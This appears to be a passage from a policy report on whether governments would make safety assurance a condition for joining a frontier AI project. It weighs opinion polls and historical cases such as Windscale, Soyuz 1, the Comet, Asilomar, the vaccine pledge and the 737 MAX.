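Voters often favour safety over speed when pollsters ask them to choose. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. In the same survey, 72% supported independent safety tests before release. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of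 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI.

In the Gallup survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead, more than think the United States is. A politician could use these polls to justify either caution or haste, and respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they favor safety. Fernández Domingos and Han's players, by contrast, had a few pounds at stake and saw a rival's moves on the screen, and they chose Unsafe more often than not. Most of the players were not Americans, so the comparison with the polls is loose.

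Few voters seem to want their country to stay out altogether. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. This partly supports the claim that voters will not back a project they believe to be unsafe, but it suggests they would be satisfied with standards that fall well short of proof. None of these polls asked whether the government should refuse to join a national or multinational project without a safety case.

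The best international evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals that varied at random in three features. Only one of these concerned safety, which made it harder to simply give the respectable answer. Proposals that put safety first did 12 percentage points better than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference was about as strong for military AI as for AI in the workplace.

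It was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, who probably resemble officials more than the average respondent does. It was weakest in India and China, and not statistically significant in China. On the third feature, whether regulation should be national or international, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules. Public support for a common rule is therefore weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that would have to agree to it first.

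## Technology races in which nations accepted more danger

The players in those experiments had a few pounds at stake. The British government faced a similar choice with far more to lose in the 1950s, when it was trying to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop it.

### Windscale and the "great prize"

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1946 the McMahon Act barred the US from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, so Britain had to develop nuclear weapons alone. In 1954 a committee of Winston Churchill's cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as destructive as an atomic bomb. According to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* in the London Review of Books, the aims were political from the start: prestige and a special nuclear relationship with the United States.

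The Soviet Union was Britain's military rival, but Britain was mostly racing to finish its nuclear tests before a ban. The two superpowers had begun to discuss one by 1955. *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that Britain had to finish testing before they reached an agreement, because it could hardly continue after they had stopped. This is an awkward precedent for pacing AI development, because a country that is behind has a reason to hurry if it expects a common limit to take effect.

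The weapons programme needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and only Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, could make it in time. Its two reactors, called piles, were huge blocks of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels. Fans cooled them by blowing air through the channels and up a tall chimney. Engineers had designed the piles to make plutonium and had improvised from the beginning. In 1950, staff trimmed a million fuel fins by hand in three weeks, according to Lorna Arnold's official history, quoted in Lowry (2017).

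To make tritium, the operators loaded Pile No. 1 with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. They also trimmed the fuel's cooling fins further, which raised output by making the pile run hotter. Technical staff warned about both changes, but their superiors overruled them. Ministers had promised a weapon "in the megaton range", but the first test, in May 1957, yielded about 0.3 megatons, and the demand for tritium grew after that.

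The pile had another problem that its designers had not understood. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape suddenly as heat. Every so often, the operators warmed the pile to release this energy gradually. They did this on 8 October 1957, thought the release was dying away, and heated the pile again. Parts of it were still getting hotter, but the pile had too few instruments to show this. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operator in charge had no formal written guidance beyond a memo of fewer than 100 words. Two days later, staff found the fuel on fire. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, finally had water pumped into the pile, at the risk of an explosion, and shut off the fans that were supplying air to the fire.

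One earlier objection had succeeded. In 1947 Terence Price, a physicist, calculated what a fire would send up the chimney and asked for filters. The chairman of the design committee told him not to be "so silly". But Sir John Cockcroft, director of the research laboratory at Harwell, came to agree with Price, and builders had to put the filters at the top of the chimneys because the lower parts were already standing. Engineers on the project called them "Cockcroft's follies". During the fire, the filters caught much of the radioactive dust but let iodine through, and the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. One calculation estimated that the fire would eventually cause around 100 fatal cancers, though later health studies have found no such increase.

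It is uncertain how far the rush for tritium caused the fire. *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold* (RogerBW, 2015), a blogger's summary of the official history, names the rush as a principal cause, along with the designers' ignorance of the energy stored in graphite. Arnold concluded that either an ordinary fuel cartridge or a tritium cartridge could have failed first. The official inquiry, led by Sir William Penney, thought the ordinary fuel more likely. A plutonium pile without tritium would have needed the same risky heatings, so it might have burned anyway. But the new cartridges added more material that could burn, and the deadline made it harder to stop and fit better instruments.

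The hoped-for partnership much more clearly affected what happened after the fire. On 24 October, two weeks after staff discovered it, President Eisenhower and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, authorised a meeting of their weapons scientists. Two days later, Penney delivered a report on the fire. He also ran the weapons laboratory that was the main user of Windscale's plutonium, so he was investigating his own supplier. Macmillan kept the report secret and published a milder account that put part of the blame on unnamed operators. *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017) quotes the radiation expert Richard Wakeford, who says that Macmillan feared the failings would endanger cooperation with Washington.

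The fire did not slow the bomb programme. On 8 November Britain exploded a weapon that did reach the megaton range, and in July 1958 Eisenhower signed a law that reopened nuclear cooperation. Macmillan called it "the great prize". The law gave special rights to an ally that had made "substantial" progress towards nuclear weapons. In practice, this made capability the condition for entry and rewarded Britain for moving fast. If Congress had instead asked to inspect British reactors, Britain's wish to join might have made Windscale safer. Macmillan evidently believed that a bad accident would count against Britain, but without inspectors, this gave him a reason to hide it.

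Neither pile ever ran again. Britain set up a nuclear inspectorate, which recruited Ronald Gausden, who was managing the piles on the day of the fire and later became the inspectorate's head. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, credits the fire with shaping risk assessment and emergency planning across the nuclear industry.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

Both sides in the Moon race lost crews within three months in 1967. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and in 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing people on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in an Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, which makes materials that would smoulder in air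 burn fiercely. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical fault, and the rising pressure held the inner hatch shut. The three men died from breathing toxic gases.

The NASA review board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* at first seems to describe rushed work. The capsule had arrived at NASA with 113 significant engineering orders still to carry out, and engineers issued 623 more later. Officials had not signed the list of conditions for starting the test but agreed orally to go ahead. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team stood by. Staff received 209 pages of revised procedures at 5:30 the evening before the test.

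But the board found that those late revisions had not contributed to the accident, and haste doesn't explain why NASA thought the test was safe. A Senate committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency" in a report excerpted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*. NASA had used pure oxygen for years without losing a crew and believed it had removed everything that could start a fire. Hilliard Paige, an executive at the contractor General Electric, had warned the Apollo programme's manager in 1966 not to rely on that record. It also wasn't obvious which design was safer. A cabin with two gases would burn less readily, but according to NASA, astronauts in it could get the bends if the pressure fell quickly.

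NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months. It installed a quick-opening hatch, replaced flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Apollo still reached the Moon in July 1969, before Kennedy's deadline. The schedule evidently had room for a long safety delay, though nobody knew that in January 1967.

On 9 March 1967 General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo 1 astronauts and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. Six weeks later Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 and died when it crashed on its return.

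The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reconstructs the Soviet decision to launch a crewed Soyuz from Russian archives and memoirs. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, and ten American crews had flown in that time. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted a success, and May Day was approaching. All three uncrewed Soyuz tests had gone wrong. One capsule was lost on its way back to Earth, and another test ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad. The third capsule came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake, and anyone on board would have died, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

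The cautious course was another uncrewed flight. Vasilii Mishin, the chief designer, asked the organisations responsible for each system whether it was ready for a crew, and most of the engineers recommended going ahead. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the improved heat shield had not been tested enough. At a meeting with the officials who supervised the defence industry, Kamanin mentioned that some cosmonauts had once had doubts, then dismissed those doubts by saying "We believe Mishin."

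The heat shield worked, but the parachutes failed. *The First Soyuz Mission Forty Years On* (Zaitsev, 2007) reports that the small braking parachute should have needed a pull of at most 1,500 kilograms to drag the main parachute from its container, but later experiments showed that it needed nearly 2,800. The backup parachute then failed to open because the braking parachute, still attached, was in its way, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground. Prudnikov was wrong about what would fail but right to want another test, because an uncrewed flight might have exposed the parachute fault even though nobody was looking for it.

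In 1990 Mishin complained that officials had always hurried the engineers, but he denied that this had led to errors. He said no supervisor would have approved a system without being certain of it. According to The Space Review, Mishin and the other managers clearly lacked full confidence in the ship. Both accounts could be partly right, because a supervisor can honestly vouch for one system even if nobody can vouch for the whole spacecraft.

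Soyuz did not carry another crew for 18 months. Benningfield (2017) says this delay ended any Soviet chance of winning the Moon race. That probably gives the accident too much weight, since the Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches.

### Sverdlovsk and a rival that had stopped

A country can keep racing after its rival has quit. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no inspections. It then secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had never believed that Nixon had ended the American one.

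This is the difficulty in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, where a developer that stops cannot quickly prove that it has stopped. The Soviet leaders may also have had a simpler motive, since a weapon is more useful when the other side has given it up.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of over a million people. According to Alibek's second-hand account, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe. One of them left a note for the supervisor, who did not record it in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

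After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died farther along the same line. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

There is no good evidence that a deadline contributed to the accident, and a missing logbook entry could cause one in any factory. But the Soviet Union had an anthrax plant because of the rivalry, and the secrecy this required ruled out independent inspectors and left doctors treating patients without knowing what had happened. The rivalry also made it easy to avoid learning from the accident. According to Alibek, the authorities responded by moving production to a new plant in Kazakhstan and making more anthrax. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped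 from Soviet weapons laboratories several times.

### The airliner that came first

The British company de Havilland gained much less than it had hoped from being first in the market for jet airliners. It wanted to get ahead of the larger American manufacturers, and in May 1952 its Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, did not enter service until 1958.

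In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC grounded its Comets. Investigators could not find the cause, so engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they suspected, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The decision to fly again was the clearest case of accepting more danger, because everyone involved knew the first crash was still unexplained.

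Government scientists then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly filled and emptied it with water under pressure to imitate the strain of flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Metal fatigue had started a crack at the corner of an opening in the cabin. In De Havilland's own fatigue test, a section of cabin had lasted far longer, but its engineers had earlier loaded that section to about twice its working pressure, which had strengthened the metal. The company had tested in good faith and got the wrong answer, which is more worrying for anyone hoping to rely on safety assurance than if it had skipped the test.

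De Havilland's redesigned Comet began transatlantic service in 1958, three weeks before the 707, but airlines preferred the American aircraft. De Havilland built just over 100 Comets of all types, while Boeing built about a thousand 707s, counting military versions. The crashes delayed de Havilland by four years and let its competitors learn about metal fatigue from its failures, much as companies in Choi and colleagues' model gain by waiting to learn from a rival. But the 707 was also bigger and could fly further, so it might well have outsold the Comet even without the crashes.

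### The race the United States left

Britain and France agreed by treaty in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. Two years later, a new British government wanted to cancel the project but continued, partly because the treaty had no exit clause and France could have sued. Leicht's plan for a middle-power AI project would bind its members in a similar way. The Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144, and Kennedy announced an American competitor in 1963. Boeing won the contract to design it, and the US government paid most of the development cost.

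Congress stopped the money in March 1971. Opponents had several objections:

- Supersonic aircraft make a loud boom along their whole path. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see whether people would get used to it, and more than a quarter of those surveyed said that they could not.
- James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told Congress that exhaust from a large fleet might thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer.
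- Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed paying for an airliner that private investors would not finance.

The votes were so close that any of these objections could have decided them. The House voted 215 to 204 and the Senate 51 to 46, so the project would have survived if six representatives or three senators had changed sides. Noise was also a financial problem, because an aircraft that could not fly at full speed over land had fewer profitable routes, so airlines would buy fewer. Cost was probably essential to the outcome, since Congress was being asked for public money, while the environmental campaign made the project unpopular enough to cancel. The risk of crashes played little part. Congress withdrew partly because of possible harm to the public, but this is a weak example of a government insisting on safety assurance.

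The countries that stayed in the race gained little. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing 14 people, and the Soviet Union later carried passengers on the model for only seven months. Fourteen Concordes entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. In 1971, supporters of the American project warned that the United States would lose its leadership in aviation, but it kept that lead, mostly by selling slower aircraft.

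### Did haste cause the disasters?

People remember Windscale and Soyuz 1 because they ended badly. Suppose that 80 of 100 technology programmes are rushed and that one in ten ends in disaster, whatever its pace. A historian who studied only the ten disasters would find that about eight happened in rushed programmes, even though rushing did not affect the risk.

The Moon race provides some of the missing cases, in which countries took risks and avoided disaster. The ten Gemini flights were part of the same race and also used pure oxygen in the cabin, but none of the capsules caught fire. The Soviet Union sent up the first spacewalker in 1965 without a fully successful test flight beforehand. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on a type of rocket that had never carried a crew and had suffered serious engine trouble on its last test. NASA did this partly because the lunar lander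 was late and partly because it feared a Soviet crew would get there first. All three astronauts came home, and most people remember the flight as bold. If the engines had failed again, the flight would probably be listed among the disasters caused by racing.

Organisations also rush when they have no rival. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 found that managers had been under pressure from a deadline for building the International Space Station, a project in which the United States and Russia were partners.

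Knowing how a story ends also changes how people tell it. The flight recordings, which The Space Review's researchers transcribed, show that Komarov spoke calmly throughout, but after his death a legend spread that he had gone down raging at the engineers. The 209 pages of late procedures before the Apollo fire made no difference, though they look damning in hindsight.

The warnings about Windscale's cartridges and Prudnikov's request for another test are the better evidence for the effect of racing, because they came before the accidents, when people could not have known the outcome. In each case, somebody proposed a specific precaution and the people in charge rejected it while under pressure to deliver. This supports the claim that races make governments accept more danger, but it can't show how often the extra danger leads to disaster.

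### Joining or waiting

No government in these cases made proof of safety a condition for entering the race. Safety came up later, usually because an engineer or scientist raised it, and the case of Price's filters suggests that getting action depended heavily on finding a senior ally. After the accidents, Britain and the two space programmes made real improvements and kept going. Only the United States gave up a race, and it did so before its airliner had flown.

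These cases may not rule out that governments would refuse a more dangerous technology. Most of the harm in them was local, so a country could avoid nearly all of it by staying out.

| Danger | Who might be harmed | Could a country avoid it by staying out? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in a reactor | Mostly people living downwind | Mostly |
| Failure of a spacecraft | The crew | Yes |
| Leak of anthrax | Workers and neighbours of the plant | Yes |
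| Supersonic airliners | Passengers, people under the flight path, perhaps everyone if the ozone thinned | Mostly |
| Loss of control of AI | Everyone | Only if its refusal stopped the project or made it safer |

Governments therefore had a better reason to hold back from these technologies than most now have to hold back from AI over loss of control, and they still mostly went ahead. Under the earlier decision rule, they must have put a high value on what they would gain by joining or lose by being left behind. The American supersonic airliner was an exception, but it is consistent with the rule because airlines that wanted a supersonic aircraft could buy a Concorde. A government that expects to buy frontier AI later might wait for the same reason, but not if it thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest.

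How much danger a nation accepts also depends on whether it can still join later. Boeing entered the jet market years after de Havilland and did better. Britain hurried because it believed a test ban would permanently close its way into the nuclear partnership. The multinational AI memo warns governments that latecomers risk lasting weakness, which encourages them to sign quickly. To attract countries that insist on a safety case first, it could promise founders' terms to any country that joins after the safety work is done.

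## Technologies in which safety became a condition of entry

When the United States reopened nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, it wanted evidence of progress towards a bomb and did not ask to inspect British reactors. By contrast, foreign airlines can expand in the American market only if their home country has passed a safety assessment.

### Air safety ratings

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed other countries against the minimum standards of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which are looser than the FAA's own rules. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, inspectors judge how well a country oversees its airlines rather than the individual airlines. They examine eight areas, including the country's aviation law, the training of its technical staff and whether its regulator gets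 safety problems fixed.

Countries that pass are in Category 1. If a country falls into Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and American airlines can no longer sell seats on those flights under their own names. An airline from that country that doesn't yet fly to the United States can't start. *Delving into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that a country with an air safety agreement goes straight into Category 2 if it hasn't admitted inspectors within 60 days.

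According to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), two-thirds of the authorities that the FAA first assessed had deficiencies, and by 2022 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the FAA removes countries from the list after a period without flights to the United States or much contact with its staff, so a country that fails and gives up eventually stops counting as a failure. John Barbagallo, who managed the FAA's international programmes, said it had brought more than 100 countries into compliance "because the program has teeth". His claim is hard to reconcile with the FAA's figures at the time, when 22 of the 102 countries it had audited were failing. Israel was one of the 22, so being a close American ally did not guarantee a pass.

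The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating from Category 1 in May 2021 because the country failed to meet several ICAO standards, according to *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Argus calculated in *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) that Mexican airlines' share of traffic between Mexico and the United States fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023. The head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the loss at more than $1 billion (Madry, 2023), though an industry lobby has a reason to choose a high figure. Foreign airlines could still add flights, so Mexico's competitors gained from its failure. Mexico rewrote its aviation standards, accepted technical help from the FAA and regained Category 1 after 28 months.

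Madry reports that in the week after the FAA finished its 2023 audit, Mexico's regulator said it would temporarily accept expired medical certificates from aviation workers. A new audit in 2026 found 21 gaps for Mexico to close by December, with a final ruling due in February 2027, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). The government responded by promising the regulator a bigger budget and 100 more staff, according to Na’a's *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (2026). Mexico had presumably known for years that its regulator was understaffed, but it acted when its airlines were about to lose business. Entry rules are supposed to work this way, though Mexico seems to need repeated pressure.

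The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines altogether. It can also ban every airline from a country whose regulator is inadequate. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reports 154 banned airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with poor oversight. The European Commission believes countries under scrutiny tend to improve so that they stay off the list. But Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off it only in June 2026, after what *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) describes as 20 years of progress. Losing the European market probably costs a small Central Asian airline much less than losing American routes costs Aeromexico.

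It is harder to establish whether all this makes flying safer. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found a relationship between countries' compliance with ICAO standards and their fatality rates. It also found links with national income and population, and a correlation can't separate the effect of good oversight from that of the newer aircraft that richer countries tend to have.

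### Reactors as the price of membership

The European Union also required Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia to close eight Soviet-designed reactors that were running when they applied to join. The two at Ignalina in Lithuania were the same basic type as the one that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The other six, at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and Bohunice in Slovakia, were an early pressurised-water design. World Nuclear News' *Funding gaps remain in decommissioning of East European reactors* explains that the accession agreements treated all eight as "non-upgradeable", so the countries had to close them early and then dismantle them.

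The existing members had an interest in the closures because fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of Europe. For the applicants, closing reactors was a sacrifice, and Ignalina alone made about 70% of Lithuania's electricity. Bulgaria had paid for upgrades to the two newer Kozloduy units and argued that they were now safe. But the agreement specified which reactors had to close and when, so Bulgaria could not keep them open by meeting a safety standard.

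All three countries closed their reactors.

| Plant | Country joined the EU | Reactors closed |
|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy, units 1 and 2 | January 2007 | 2002 |
| Kozloduy, units 3 and 4 | January 2007 | 2006 |
| Ignalina, units 1 and 2 | May 2004 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 |
| Bohunice, units 1 and 2 | May 2004 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 |

Bulgaria shut the last two Kozloduy units due for closure the day before it joined the EU. The four Lithuanian and Slovak reactors were still running after their countries had joined, when the EU could no longer refuse those countries membership.

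Those four closures are the strongest evidence here that an entry rule can hold under pressure. In an October 2008 referendum, about nine in ten Lithuanian voters chose to keep Ignalina running until a replacement was ready. Turnout was slightly too low for the result to count, and Lithuania closed the plant despite the vote. In January 2009 a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, and the Slovak government announced it would restart the Bohunice reactor it had shut days earlier. The European Commission warned that this would break the accession treaty, and Slovakia did not restart the reactor.

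EU funding helped Eastern European countries close nuclear reactors early. The European Commission (2011) accepted that early closure was an exceptional burden for countries of modest means. Elektor's *Auditors criticise decommissioning of nuclear reactors in Eastern Europe* puts the EU's commitment at €2.85 billion.

Dismantling the reactors went much less well. OSW's *Decommissioning of nuclear power plants a growing problem for the EU* (2012) describes serious delays and rising costs, and the European Court of Auditors (2016) found that the EU's funding gave the countries poor incentives to finish on time. The delays need not reflect bad faith, since dismantling is difficult everywhere. But a waste store that is three years late is harder to detect than a reactor that is still supplying the grid, because finding the delay takes an audit.

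### Safeguards and nuclear supply

Nuclear exporters also have an entry rule, but it has little to do with accidents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs these safeguards, which use accounts and inspections to check that nobody diverts material into bombs. The Fukushima plant in Japan was under safeguards when its reactors melted down in 2011, but the safeguards did not cover whether its sea wall was high enough.

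The treaty left exporters to work out which goods it covered. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), 15 states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971 to do this, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. A United Nations (2000) document lists their conditions for sales to countries outside the treaty: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and limits on re-export.

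In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its own conditions of supply in 1978. In 1992 the group began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only on the imported items. In 2011 it tightened its rules for the most sensitive technology, which can make bomb material directly. *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2011) quotes the new text, which requires buyers to belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it.

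Most countries accept these terms, and the exceptions have depended on what the suppliers wanted. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities, at the urging of the United States, which saw India as a partner and a market. China kept building reactors in Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, and said that an older agreement covered them. When there are several suppliers, each has a reason to make exceptions for its own partners. The rule also requires much less of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

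### Biologists who paused

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before any gatekeeper existed. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes from a tumour virus. In 1974, a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

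The halt was voluntary and, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, widely accepted. It lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be riskier. These precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The statement deferred a few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

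In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules for the laboratories it funded, and could withdraw funding from those that broke them. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene and used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, repeated the work with an approved carrier, and still beat Harvard.

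The pause worked partly because scientists lost little by stopping. The people who asked for it were leaders in the field, their closest rivals stopped too, and none of them had shareholders waiting for a product. Compliance was also fairly easy to check, because scientists who want credit have to publish. But this check did not cover anyone working in secret. While academic biologists were debating containment, the Soviet weapons programme was starting to use the same techniques on pathogens.

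### The vaccine makers' pledge

Drug companies had far more money at stake in 2020. On 11 August Russia registered Sputnik V, a Covid-19 vaccine, after trials on 76 people and before starting a large trial. China had approved some Chinese candidates for limited emergency use, and President Trump wanted an American vaccine before the November election.

On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines pledged to seek approval only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study" (Dyer, *Covid-19*), meaning a trial with thousands of volunteers. The signatories included Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, which were direct competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vaccine CEOs issue safety pledge amid Trump’s quest for pre-election approval* (2020) reports that the companies hoped to protect public confidence.

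The nine companies kept the promise, but doing so required little extra work. American regulators already expected evidence from a large trial, and a company needed that trial anyway to learn whether its vaccine worked. Safety testing and product development were largely the same activity, so the safety-performance trade-off was small. Several companies could also succeed at once, so the race was not very decisive in Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms.

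On the day of the pledge, AstraZeneca suspended its trials to investigate a possible severe reaction in a British volunteer, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge*. The British trial restarted within days, but the American one stayed paused for more than six weeks while Pfizer and Moderna continued theirs. The pause was one of several reasons AstraZeneca never won approval in the United States.

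Russia gained less than its four-month head start suggests, and it lost much of the market by skipping the test. Its mass vaccination began in December, the same month as Britain's and America's. Early results from the large trial put Sputnik V's efficacy at about 92%, so the decision did not lead to a medical disaster. But in early 2021 about six in ten Russians told the pollster Levada that they did not want the vaccine, and neither the European regulator nor the World Health Organization had approved it by the end of 2022.

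### When the gatekeeper's own industry is racing

The FAA, which grades other countries' regulators, also has to certify Boeing's aircraft. In 2011 Boeing was planning a new airliner when American Airlines, a loyal customer, placed a huge order that included Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead, which would be faster and cheaper.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. The company had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would need no simulator training to fly the MAX, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. These commitments gave Boeing a strong reason to describe MCAS as a minor change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's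 own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the software fault, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

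A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, along with faulty engineering assumptions and weak oversight. Competition explains why Boeing resisted anything that would have required more pilot training, but it can't explain everything, since Congress and the FAA had been handing certification work to manufacturers for years before the MAX.

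Aviation regulators normally accept each other's certificates, and most had relied on the FAA's for the Boeing 737 MAX. But China grounded the plane the day after its second crash, and the EU followed a day later, while the FAA was still defending it. The United States grounded it on 13 March 2019. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020, and the European regulator approved it about ten weeks later, after finishing its own review. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, though trade tensions may have contributed to the delay.

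As buyers, these states set their own condition and enforced it against the most powerful regulator in the industry. They needed very little technical knowledge. Two new aircraft had crashed in similar ways within five months, so grounding the model was sensible even without knowing about MCAS.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Gatekeepers | Could others see compliance? | What outsiders lost | Did safety slow the leader? |
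|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air safety ratings | One for each market | Mostly, with repeated inspections | New routes and ticket sales | No |
| Reactor closures | One, the EU | Closure yes, dismantling less so | EU membership | No |
| Nuclear supply | Several exporters | Mostly, at declared sites | Fuel and equipment | Very little |
| Recombinant DNA | None, then mainly the NIH | Yes, if scientists published | Funding and reputation | Yes, by about seven months |
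| Vaccines | Several regulators | Yes, from trial data | Approval and public trust | Slightly |
| 737 MAX | The FAA, then many | Only after two crashes | Boeing lost sales worldwide | Yes, by 20 months in the US |

In the top three rows, the gatekeepers gave up almost nothing by imposing their entry rules. American airlines did not have to slow down when the FAA downgraded Mexico, and France kept its reactors when Lithuania closed Ignalina. Leaders slowed down for safety only when they were worried themselves, as in 1974, or after 346 people had died.

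### How far frontier AI resembles them

A middle power could plausibly face a single strong gatekeeper. The United States and a few partners control most of the supply of advanced chips, and a country that lost access to them would struggle to build frontier AI. MacAskill's plan to cut non-members off from AI-related trade would increase the penalty for refusing. But a country without American AI can download a Chinese model about three months behind it, whereas Mexico could not get landing rights in Texas from anyone else. The situation is closer to nuclear supply, where a rule lasts as long as the main suppliers want the same thing. No outside body can refuse entry to the United States or China, which already lead frontier AI development.

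Inspectors could verify compliance only partly. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could count chips roughly as the IAEA counts plutonium. But the IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about eight kilograms of plutonium, whereas the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. An inventory also wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, as it would if someone had stolen plutonium, because the original stays in place.

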